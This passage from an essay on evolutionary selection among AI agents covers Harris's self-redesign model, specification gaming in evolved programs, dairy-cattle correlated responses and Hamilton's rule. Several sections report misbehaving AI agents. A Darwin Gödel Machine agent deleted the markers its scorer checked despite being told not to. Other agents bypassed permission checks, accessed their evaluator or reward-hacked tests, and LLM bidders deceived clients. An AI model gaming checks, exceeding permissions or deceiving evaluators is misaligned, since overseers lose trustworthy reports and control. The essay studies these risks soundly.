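In two dimensions, the exponent is 1. On a narrow peak of height 2.0 with *ν* = 1, the bracket is about 0.38, and the population multiplies by about 0.76 each generation, so it would shrink even without competitors. On a lower but broader peak, of height 1.5 with *ν* = 0.1, the bracket is about 0.73 and the factor is about 1.09. The population on the lower peak therefore wins, even though the best agent on the higher peak leaves a third more copies than the best agent on the lower one. If mutations are a tenth as large, *ν* drops a hundredfold on both peaks, the factors become about 1.81 and 1.45, and the population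 on the higher peak wins.

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this prediction in Avida. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, programs from the low-mutation populations tended to replicate faster. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, add that in two pairs the low-mutation program was more than ten times as fast.

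The researchers then let the two strains in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster strain won at low rates, as expected, and the slower strain won at high rates. The switch required a lot of mutation, about 1.25 mutations per copy in one example that Wilke and Adami show. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps in speed made the test hard for the slower strains.

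Wilke and Adami explain the result by multiplying a strain's replication speed by the fraction of its offspring that are viable. Suppose strain A replicates 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only one in ten of A's mutations is harmless, compared with one in five of B's, and all other mutations are fatal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's are viable, so A's speed gives it the advantage. If nearly all offspring carry one, only about 10% of A's and 20% of B's are viable, and B has the advantage despite replicating more slowly.

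How a program becomes robust is less clear. Digital organisms of fixed length also became more robust, usually by giving up speed, so extra code that does nothing is not necessary. Wilke and Adami mention redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions as possible contributors. They also note that virologists had not yet clearly shown the effect in viruses, which mutate at comparable rates. Harris cites a 2007 experiment on RNA viruses as confirmation.

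Caltech's account of the experiment describes the robust genotypes as unselfish and suggests that selection at high mutation rates acts on a group of mutants instead of the individual. The group is a family of close relatives, and no single member's copying speed predicts the outcome. But "unselfish" is misleading if it suggests cooperation. A robust program copies itself more slowly but leaves more working descendants. No unrelated program benefits, and the trade-off would be the same if the members of the strain never affected one another.

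### Programs that design their successors

In the bell-shaped model, mutations are small and equally likely in every direction. Neither is likely to be true of an AI system that writes its own successor, so Harris replaces the landscape with a tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. The tree is simplified in that its branches run one way and never rejoin, but arriving at the same program twice is very unlikely because the number of different programs that could fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits.

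In this model, people control fitness by allotting computing power, but they do not control design. A program's code and the machine that runs it determine what the program proposes, and people can only decide whether to run the result. Harris says AI systems already have a substantial and growing role in designing their successors, so he regards the model as a first step towards describing a process that has begun.

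These assumptions do not guarantee that fitness rises. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, in which each program can design only one successor. The population never contains more than one type, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. If each program happens to be worse than the last, mean fitness may fall to zero. A system intelligent enough to redesign itself would presumably avoid this. But Harris notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a better design, in which case a program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do.

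He therefore measures the success of a whole lineage. He starts with one unit of a program and counts its descendants after *s* generations. This count is the product of the lineage's mean fitness in each generation so far. The *s*-th root of the count is the average growth factor per generation, and the value it approaches as *s* grows without limit is the lineage exponent. The exponent is thus a long-run geometric mean, across generations, of the ordinary average fitness of the lineage's programs alive in each generation. For lineages whose average growth factor never settles, Harris uses upper and lower limits.

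Bad generations pull the geometric mean down sharply. Suppose one lineage's mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1, while another's stays at 2.2. The first has an ordinary average of 2.5 over time, but its lineage exponent is the square root of 4 × 1, which is 2. After ten generations it has 1,024 descendants, while the steady lineage has about 2,656. A single generation with fitness zero would end a lineage, however well it had done before.

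A descendant can easily have a lower exponent than its ancestor but never a higher one, because whatever the descendant achieves also counts towards the ancestor's lineage. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program designs a better or a worse successor with equal probability. The original program has fitness 1. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on, so a lineage that always improves approaches fitness 2. After a single step down, a lineage can no longer approach 2. The descendants of a program that took such a step may be numerous for a while, but their share of the population eventually shrinks towards zero.

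### Locked copies

Harris looks for a condition that would guarantee rising fitness and first tries a weak one, in which every program has at least some fixed probability, *η*, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself. The long-run geometric mean is then at least *η* times the highest fitness that the tree allows. With *η* = 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum, and mean fitness can still swing up and down forever.

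A stronger condition requires each program to produce, with probability at least *η*, a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Harris proves that under this condition, if fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and *η* is 0.1. An unlocked program, however fit, sends at least a tenth of its offspring into locked lines, so the unlocked part of its family can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 every generation. Locked copies with fitness 1.95 have no such loss, so they grow by a factor of 1.95 and outgrow all the unlocked programs and any less fit locked copies.

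The drawback of this guarantee is that locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves, eventually make up nearly all of the running programs, while a shrinking minority goes on exploring. The theorem also does not establish how long this takes. It fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can then be so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring vastly outnumber all the locked copies made so far. If most of those offspring are failures, a large part of the population will be unfit, and this can happen again and again.

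*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison from a real system, in which a coding agent could rewrite its own code but not the language model that powered it. The system kept every working version in an archive. At each step it chose a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high benchmark scores and few offspring, and the parent wrote a modified version of itself. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, compared with 20% for the original.

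The best agent's line of descent included two dips, where a modified agent scored below its parent. A system that bred only from the current champion could have abandoned that line. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without the archive, in which the most recent working agent was always the parent. It made less progress, because one bad modification made the next improvements harder. The archive resembles Harris's locked copies in that no decline has to be permanent. But archived agents can still be modified, so the system does not meet his condition exactly, and his theorem does not explain its success.

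The dips also suggest that an agent's current score is an unreliable measure of its value as a parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports this mismatch between coding performance and the potential for further self-improvement. It instead evaluates an agent by the combined benchmark results of its descendants. This measure resembles the lineage exponent, although a practical system can follow a lineage for only a limited time.

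### When deception pays

Even a guaranteed rise in fitness benefits people only if the fitter programs are also more useful. Harris considers a case in which fitness and usefulness are related but not identical. Each program has a heritable level of capability and a heritable level of deception, meaning its ability to manipulate whoever evaluates it. The two traits evolve independently, and a program's fitness is the sum of their contributions.

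Harris proves that the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their highest reachable values when copies are locked and fitness has an upper limit. Suppose that capability can add at most 3 to fitness and deception at most 1. A program can reach the highest total, 4, only with the maximum of both. Since the population converges to that total, it must end up as capable and as deceptive as possible.

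Much depends on capability and deception being independent. If deception reduced capability, no program could maximise both, and selection would favour the best available compromise. Suppose honest programs can reach a capability worth 3, while deceptive ones reach only 2.5. If deception adds 1, deceptive programs win with 3.5, and people end up with systems that are less capable as well as dishonest. If it adds only 0.3, deceptive programs total 2.8 and honest ones win. So the result does not establish that deception must evolve. It applies where deceiving the evaluator reliably helps a program and does it little harm, which in practice depends on how often evaluators catch deception and how they respond.

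Even without deception, high average fitness may not be enough to protect people. Harris shows that if a program's expected benefit to people varies smoothly with its fitness and has a minimum, the average benefit converges to that of the fittest programs. But if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, there is no such minimum. The share of unfit programs may shrink towards zero without reaching it, and one of those remaining could still cause a catastrophe.

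Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, respond to one another's strategies or adapt their designs to what people do. They also cannot merge or reuse parts of earlier systems. The equations track exact proportions, as if the population were infinite, so there is no drift. Programs affect each other only by competing for a share of the total. Such a population cannot evolve cooperation or betrayal between agents, so the theorems provide no evidence about whether either would evolve.

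### Would objective criteria help?

Harris concludes from the deception result that automated assessment may at least reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators. If reproduction depends on performance on a well-defined computational task, and not on people's impressions, then deceiving people no longer helps a program reproduce. He still expects some reward hacking, in which programs score well by exploiting flaws in the test.

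Within the model, this is correct. If nothing a program does to people affects its score, deception adds nothing to fitness, and selection neither favors nor opposes it. But the proof doesn't depend on the second trait being deception. It applies to any heritable trait that adds to the score independently of capability. If the trait is skill at finding loopholes in the test, the same theorem predicts that the population will become as good as possible at finding them. An automated test therefore replaces one unwanted trait with another, and whether that is an improvement depends on the test.

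*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how this could go wrong. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check, completes its task and gets a high score. It stores the workaround as a reusable skill, and a later model trained on its work inherits the shortcut. Because the evaluator rewards finished tasks and does not check permissions, it keeps favouring unsafe changes, even if it is perfectly consistent and cannot be swayed by flattery. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that in their own system, a benchmark that omits safety could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations, though they found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents the system produced.

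Automated assessment is not always objective either. Language models often act as judges, and Gong and colleagues cite studies in which these judges were biased by an answer's style or its position in a list. An agent that happens to write in a style the judge rates highly gains an advantage unrelated to its capability, as does an agent that deceives a human evaluator.

Deception might also return indirectly. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that models which learned reward hacking in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) later misbehaved more broadly. If selection for exploiting a test had the same effect, it could favour agents that also deceive people, even though deceiving people gave them no advantage. However, that evidence comes from training individual models, and it is uncertain whether it carries over to selection among lineages.

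People decide which tasks count and when to replace a test that has become too easy. They will eventually have to replace it, because a score with an upper limit, which Harris recommends, stops distinguishing between agents once most are near the top. By Fisher's formula, selection stops when there is no variance in fitness, and further change depends on drift and the biases of the design process. If AI systems can influence the choice of a new test by misleading the people who choose it, human judgement again affects which agents reproduce, and so does the ability to manipulate that judgement.

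Objective criteria still seem useful for Harris's narrow purpose, since they remove a direct reward for fooling people. Gong and colleagues would add security checks to the selection process and test accepted changes independently. But any check that determines which agents reproduce becomes part of the fitness function, and an unsafe agent that passes it gains as much as a safe one. An independent test avoids this only as long as people do not use its results to choose which agents to copy.

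## What happens to traits that nobody chose to reward?

A fitness score measures only part of what an agent does, but selection on the score can change the rest too. For example, a variant may score highly without doing the task its breeder intended, as when agents in Harris's model gain by deceiving their evaluators. Unrewarded traits can also change when the score measures exactly what the breeder wants, because selection on one trait changes any heritable trait that shares a cause with it.

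### Scoring well without doing the task

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose evolving programs had surprised them, and many concern faulty fitness scores. Peter Krcah, for example, bred simulated creatures built from blocks to jump. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well while standing still. He then scored them by how high the block that started nearest the ground rose, and got creatures with a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. These scored almost ten times better without jumping, because they kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

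Another case involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which were stored in separate files. One variant deleted those files. With no answers to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to every program in the population, including that variant. The variant gained no advantage, but selection could no longer favor working programs over broken ones.

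In the most elaborate case, Charles Ofria was using Avida to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication during the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. This didn't require them to understand that they were being tested. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents in the test environment, so fast mutants survived if they happened not to replicate quickly there.

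Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication still sped up. Organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that earned them extra processor time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so a lineage that passed once could keep its advantage until its copies mutated again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

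Lehman and colleagues picked surprising stories from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often scores fail like this. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) gives figures for language-model agents that repeatedly revise code. The agents could see one set of scores, while the researchers held back a set of more realistic tests. On a benchmark of code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without any gain on the hidden tests, as did 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm problems.

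### Traits that move together

The selection term in the Price equation can be large for a trait that has no effect on fitness, because the trait tends to occur alongside another that affects fitness.

*Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) gives the example of a population in which shorter individuals reproduce more and weight makes no difference. Shorter individuals also tend to be lighter, so the parents of the next generation weigh less than average. Their offspring will weigh less too if the link between height and weight is heritable, but not if it comes only from differences in diet.

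For two traits, the standard equation for the expected change in weight is

*change in weight = G_hw × β_h + G_w × β_w*

The selection gradients *β_h* and *β_w* measure how strongly fitness depends on height and on weight when the other trait stays the same. *G_w* is the heritable variance in weight, and *G_hw* is the heritable covariance between height and weight. If weight has no effect on fitness, *β_w* is zero, but the product *G_hw β_h* can still change the average weight. Breeders call this a correlated response. *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data* (2019) gives two possible causes: one gene may affect both traits, or offspring may tend to inherit certain variants of different genes together.

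Dairy cattle provide a well-documented case. Between 1964 and 2004, breeders of American Holsteins selected mainly for milk production. Annual yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg per cow, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964, in the same conditions as a selected line. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, so *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) attributes the decline in fertility to selection for milk rather than to changes in feeding or farm routines. Some of the genome regions that selection had changed contain 198 genes involved in fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower fertility.

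### A market that charged for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues made a similar comparison in their arithmetic market. They ran three versions of the experiment ten times each, with questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The twenty agents passed on system prompts that began as variations on a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

In two of the versions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other instead charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent then took its place, with a prompt rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral version had no money and removed agents at random, with turnover at least as high as the average in either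 market. The table gives averages over the ten runs of each version.

| | Fines for errors | Charge for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy in last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer in first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer in last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens roughly halved their use, but accuracy also collapsed, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The researchers had switched off the model's extended thinking, so it had to write out any working as part of its answer, and prompts that saved tokens discouraged this. One late prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market told agents to work step by step and check their calculations. Neither the agents nor the model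 that rewrote their prompts had information about how the market paid, so they could not have been reducing accuracy as a strategy to earn more.

Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong within the neutral runs, at 0.78, so selection did not create it; it comes from how the model does arithmetic.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment on cooperation among language-model agents could not rule out mutation bias from rewriting strategies. Their own experiment used neutral runs as a control. Token use rose significantly in the market that fined errors, from 312 to 443, but it also rose to 383 in the neutral runs, and the difference between the two final figures could easily be chance. Without the control, the rise would have looked like an effect of selection. The researchers therefore attribute the other three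 changes to selection, but not this one. The two declines in the token market are particularly convincing, because any bias in the rewriting seems to have pushed accuracy and token use up.

The payment rules may also explain why the token market lost so many lineages. An agent in that market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so at the final average of 160 it was still losing 60 units a round and heading for bankruptcy. In the other market, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy and gained about 70 units a round at the final average of 94%. Bankruptcies averaged about two a round in the token market and fewer than one in the other. In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

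The experiment shows that selection can ruin an unrewarded trait, but gives little idea of how often this happens. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a task on which writing more was known to help, adjusted some settings after a pilot, and tested only one model. An agent with a calculator could probably be both brief and accurate, in which case the correlation might disappear. Correlations in animals also depend on conditions. *The unpaved road towards efficient selective breeding in insects* (2024) cites an experiment on vinegar flies in which selection on body mass changed development time only when the flies were poorly fed.

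### Breeding coding agents

Developers now use selection to improve coding agents. They usually leave the language model unchanged and vary the harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent agent reads the logs of its benchmark results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. The agents could not change those rules. This is a breeder scenario, even though nobody approves each agent by hand.

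Agents gamed the score when Zhang and colleagues gave the system another goal. Given very long inputs, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a use of a tool that never happened, along with made-up results. The researchers tried to breed agents that would prevent this. Real tool use left special markers in a log, and the scoring code treated copies of these markers in the model's own text as a sign of hallucination.

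One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers that the scoring code looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. Another agent reduced the problem itself but scored 1.67, so selection on the score alone would have favoured the first agent. The scoring code was hidden from the agents in this experiment, and gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

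*Harmony Harness* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports a milder form of gaming in repeated runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on software security flaws. Several descendants had built-in assumptions about the tasks used for selection. One treated every flaw as the same kind of memory error in the same part of the code. Such an agent may score well during selection but fail on new tasks.

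Gaming can also spread through inheritance. A variant that cheats its way to a very high score may become the parent of much of the next generation. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent inspects each candidate's code and prevents any it suspects of cheating from becoming parents.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Salesforce that breeds harnesses. It is another breeder scenario, because it has an explicit fitness function. The researchers say they mean "natural selection" literally, since nobody picks the winners by hand, but they chose the benchmarks whose automatic checks determine fitness. They also set the rule that a new variant must improve on its parent overall without losing more than a small amount on tasks the parent could solve.

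A score used for selection can be very misleading. In one experiment with command-line tasks, the score rose from 50.5% to 100% during evolution. On 41 tasks that played no part in selection, the evolved agent solved 28, compared with 25 for the original. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the score used during evolution came from changing subsets of the training tasks, but most of the apparent gain did not carry over to the 41 tasks.

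Cheating, however, became rarer in a different DarwinX experiment. The team checked how agents completed 1,260 tasks in web applications. The original agent broke the rules in 293 attempts, for example by accessing the system that evaluated it. The evolved agent did so in 17. The success rate, counting those attempts as failures, rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. The evolved harness gave the agent better ways to complete tasks within the application, so it had less need for shortcuts. Safeguards active during the runs may also have helped, and the Salesforce researchers did not separate the two effects.

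*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) reports a similar improvement. For eight days, a system rewrote a research agent and kept the versions that did best on hidden evaluations. The rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although that rate was not used in selection. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the drop, and it may be partly due to luck, since the result comes from one line of seven accepted rewrites and 38 test cases. Still, unrewarded traits need not get worse, because if the changes that raise a score also make cheating less useful, selection can reduce cheating even if it is not measured.

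### Deception in a bidding contest

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition makes language-model agents more deceptive. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client chose between them using only their public statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared the statements with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once.

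Even before any rewriting, all six models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of their sessions when the instructions didn't mention deception. After rewriting, the lowest figure was 90%. The proportion of turns containing deception rose more clearly, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, whose win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The win rate may also have risen for other reasons, since a rewrite could make a bid more persuasive without making it less honest.

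Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. Their experiment does not show this, because it had no population in which some agents left more copies than others. The agents changed only through learning, by revising their own instructions.

Honesty could also succeed. With the reflection steered towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, though about 40% of its turns still contained deception. But deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen3-Max won every contract after guidance towards deception but only 67% after guidance towards honesty.

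The client could not check the private descriptions, which made deception unusually safe. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their contest may not capture the long-term effects of reputation. If clients remembered who misled them, an agent that won one contract with false claims might lose the next several.

### When would better measurement help?

If agents score well without doing the task, a score that measures the task more closely can solve the problem. Ofria did this by tracking replication in the population he cared about instead of in a separate test. Krcah also changed the score, but agents could still score well without doing the task, in a different way.

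People can look for loopholes in advance but will probably miss some. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models modify programs and an automatic score guides their evolution. Before each experiment, another AI agent reviewed the setup for known weaknesses and caught many common ones, but new forms of reward hacking still appeared during evolution. One program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Users could write a better score only after seeing what was wrong with the old one.

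Measuring a trait that is correlated with the selected one does not stop it from changing. Ma and colleagues could track falling fertility closely, but cows would keep becoming less fertile until breeders changed which animals they bred. The selection criterion has to include the correlated trait, and the more strongly the two traits conflict, the more this slows improvement in the original one.

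*Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) reports an estimated genetic correlation of −0.38 between protein yield and conception in Israeli cows. Suppose each trait has a heritable variance of 1. Selection with a gradient of 1 on protein alone raises protein by 1 and lowers conception by 0.38. If breeders add a gradient of 0.5 on conception, protein rises by 1 − 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.81, and conception rises by 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12. They give up about a fifth of the gain in protein, and conception improves slightly instead of declining.

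A stronger conflict between two traits leaves much less room to improve both. In the arithmetic experiment, the correlation between accuracy and saving tokens was −0.82. This describes the agents' behaviour and not necessarily what they inherited. If the heritable correlation were the same, a gradient of 1 on both traits would improve each by only 0.18 on the same scale. At a correlation of −1, no combination of gradients could improve both. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest following up with a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, which would show how much both can improve in practice.

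Evidence from cattle suggests that adding a neglected trait to the breeding criteria can help. Norway added fertility in 1972. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that several measures of fertility stayed fairly constant in Norwegian Red cattle from 1985 to 2005, while fertility declined globally. Israel added conception in 2000, and since then the estimated genetic merit of its cows has risen for both conception and protein. Their actual conception rate still fell, from 55.6% for cows born in 1983 to 46.5% for those born in 2018, so genetic improvement did not offset the other influences on fertility.

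American breeders added a measure of fertility only in 2003, almost forty years after the start of the decline that Ma and colleagues studied. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that pregnancy rates have risen since 2000, partly because of selection for reproductive traits and partly because of better management. Developers of coding agents could notice such problems sooner by keeping an unselected line for comparison, as the University of Minnesota did with its cattle, but only if they thought to measure the trait that had changed.

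## When does selection favour agents that help others?

Fertility declined in dairy cows because it is genetically linked to milk yield. Helping is at a more direct disadvantage, since it reduces the helper's own reproduction and benefits another agent. Yet helping is common in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes an extreme case, in which sterile workers in ant, bee and termite colonies spend their lives helping the queen reproduce.

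Selection can favour helping if enough of the benefit goes to other helpers. Kinship, location, memory and reputation can all bring this about. Selection can also favour helping when agents share a stake in the outcome or when it acts on whole teams.

### Why defectors take over a well-mixed population

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a cost of *c* = 1 and a benefit of *b* = 3, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators when partners meet at random. The replicator equation describes how the share of cooperators, *x*, then changes in a population so large that drift is negligible:

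*dx/dt = x × (w_C − w̄)*

Here *dx/dt* is the rate of change, *w_C* is the fitness of cooperators and *w̄* is again mean fitness.

If payoffs determine fitness, *w_C* is 3*x* − 1 and the mean is *x*(3*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*)3*x*, which simplifies to 2*x*. The equation becomes

*dx/dt = x × (3x − 1 − 2x) = −x(1 − x)*

The cooperators' share of the population falls whenever both types are present. It drops from 99% to 1% in about 9.2 units of time, while the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02. Giving every agent the same extra fitness would not help cooperators, because the extra amount cancels out.

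### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Now suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector's partner with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The difference is *r*, so cooperators receive *rb* more help than defectors on average, and they pay *c* for the help they give. The equation is then

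*dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c)*

Cooperation spreads when *rb* > *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *r* must exceed one third. At *r* = 0.5 cooperators have an advantage of 0.5, and at *r* = 0.2 they have a disadvantage of 0.4. The share of cooperators does not affect the threshold. When partners meet at random, *r* is zero even if 99% of agents cooperate, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator.

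In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published the condition *rb* > *c*, now called Hamilton's rule. In his version *r* is genetic relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. Relatedness matters because relatives are more likely than random members of the population to carry the same genes, including any gene for helping.

### Robots that could share their food

Biologists can rarely measure how much helping reduces an animal's fitness and increases the recipient's. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by simulating robots, which let them set both effects and the robots' relatedness.

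Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items towards the white wall of an arena. Each robot had a neural network with 33 inherited connection weights. One output determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, worth *c*, or gave it up so that the other seven could split a benefit of *b*.

Each population had 200 groups of eight robots, and the researchers varied relatedness by changing how many robots in each group were clones of each other. A group of eight clones had a relatedness of 1. A group of seven clones and one outsider had a relatedness of 0.75, because that is the chance that two randomly chosen members are clones of each other. The robots foraged in groups but competed to reproduce across the whole population of 1,600, so helping a group member did not mean helping an especially close competitor.

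The team tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations. Robots initially shared about half of the items they collected. Sharing became common whenever *r* exceeded *c/b* and rare whenever *r* was below it, though mutation kept it from reaching 100% or zero. When *r* equalled *c/b*, average sharing stayed near half but differed widely between populations, as drift would produce.

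These results are strong evidence that the rule can predict evolution in a fairly complicated system. Many derivations of the rule assume that each mutation has a small effect and acts independently of other genes. In the robots, many mutations had large effects, and a mutation's effect depended on another gene in about 59% of the cases tested. But Waibel and colleagues kept the simplifying assumption that a shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared.

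### Is Hamilton's rule a general law?

The main objection to Hamilton's rule as a general law concerns cases where costs and benefits do not simply add up. Suppose that two cooperators who meet each receive a bonus of 0.5. They now earn 2.5 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator still earns 3, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is 0.25, the cooperators' advantage is

*0.25 × 3 − 1 + 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75x) = 0.375x − 0.125*

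Cooperation spreads only if more than a third of the population already cooperates. Fixed values of *b* and *c* can't produce this threshold, because *rb* − *c* would then be the same for every fraction *x* of cooperators.

Defenders of the rule can instead estimate *b* and *c* by regression, a statistical method that finds the average effects of an agent's own behaviour and its partner's behaviour on the agent's fitness. When 10% of agents cooperate, the regression gives *b* = 3.13 and *c* = 0.87, so *rb* is 0.78, which is less than *c*, and cooperation declines. At 60%, *b* is 3.28 and *c* is 0.72, so *rb* is 0.82, which is more than *c*, and cooperation spreads. The rule is correct both times, but only because the regression gives new values of *b* and *c* as the population changes.

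van Veelen, Allen and colleagues, in *Inclusive Fitness*, conclude that the rule's generality depends on how one defines costs and benefits. With the regression definition, it always gives the direction of selection. Under the alternative they consider, costs and benefits are the changes in fitness that would follow if an agent behaved differently. In the example, switching to cooperation costs an agent 1 if its partner defects but only 0.5 if its partner cooperates, so there is no single cost to put into the rule.

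Critics can therefore object that the regression version is too flexible to explain much. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that this version covers every case of natural selection, even those where *r* is zero, and that people can reasonably dispute what it explains. By contrast, Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, writes that the theory built on the rule combines simplicity, generality and accuracy.

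Both sides are partly right. Like the Price equation, the regression version separates the causes of a change without predicting it. It draws attention to who receives help, which is often the right thing to investigate. But someone designing a population of agents usually needs a prediction, and *rb* > *c* gives one only if *b* and *c* stay roughly constant as the population changes. The robot experiment was designed to meet that condition, so its results don't refute the objection.

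### Directing help at relatives

Waibel's team put clones together, so the robots did not need to recognise one another. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) gave digital organisms in Avida several ways to choose whom to help. Each of 3,600 organisms occupied a cell on a grid and could donate energy to its neighbours. A donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, which let the recipient run its program faster. The ancestor made no donations, but mutations could insert donation instructions into its descendants' code. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times and counted at most 100 donations per organism.

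One instruction let an organism donate to its parent or offspring, and organisms evolved to use it almost as often as the limit allowed. Without that instruction, selection acted against donations to random neighbours, even though offspring usually stayed close to their parents. Living near relatives was therefore not enough to make selection favour indiscriminate help. One likely reason is that neighbours also competed for the same cells, so donating to them strengthened an organism's closest rivals.

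Genetic similarity proved a better guide than kinship to which organisms to help. Sexual reproduction mixed the organisms' genomes, and about 35% of donations to kin had gone to recipients that differed from the donor by more than 15 mutations in a genome of 100 instructions. When Clune and colleagues added an instruction that donated only to organisms within 15 mutations of the donor, organisms used it about 90 times each and donated to kin fewer than 10 times.

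The researchers then tried a green beard mechanism, named after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. In their version, organisms donated only to others that had made at least one such donation. This should have been more accurate than kinship or similarity, but it failed to compete with similarity. An organism that donated once qualified for as much help as one that donated 100 times, so selection favoured doing the minimum. When the researchers raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, organisms evolved to donate about that many times.

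Donations to kin did not have this problem. An organism that gave less than its relatives could exploit only those relatives. Once its descendants had replaced them, the descendants could receive donations only from each other, and more generous families outcompeted them. A green beard also worked when organisms were made to donate only to those that donated exactly as often as they did. This version outcompeted the others even when offspring landed at random places on the grid, so assortment does not require family ties or nearby relatives.

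However, selection for helping requires reliable information. In this experiment, selection acted on instructions that the researchers had written, and they ensured that the information those instructions provided was always accurate. Organisms could not fake kinship or a record of donations, though software agents might.

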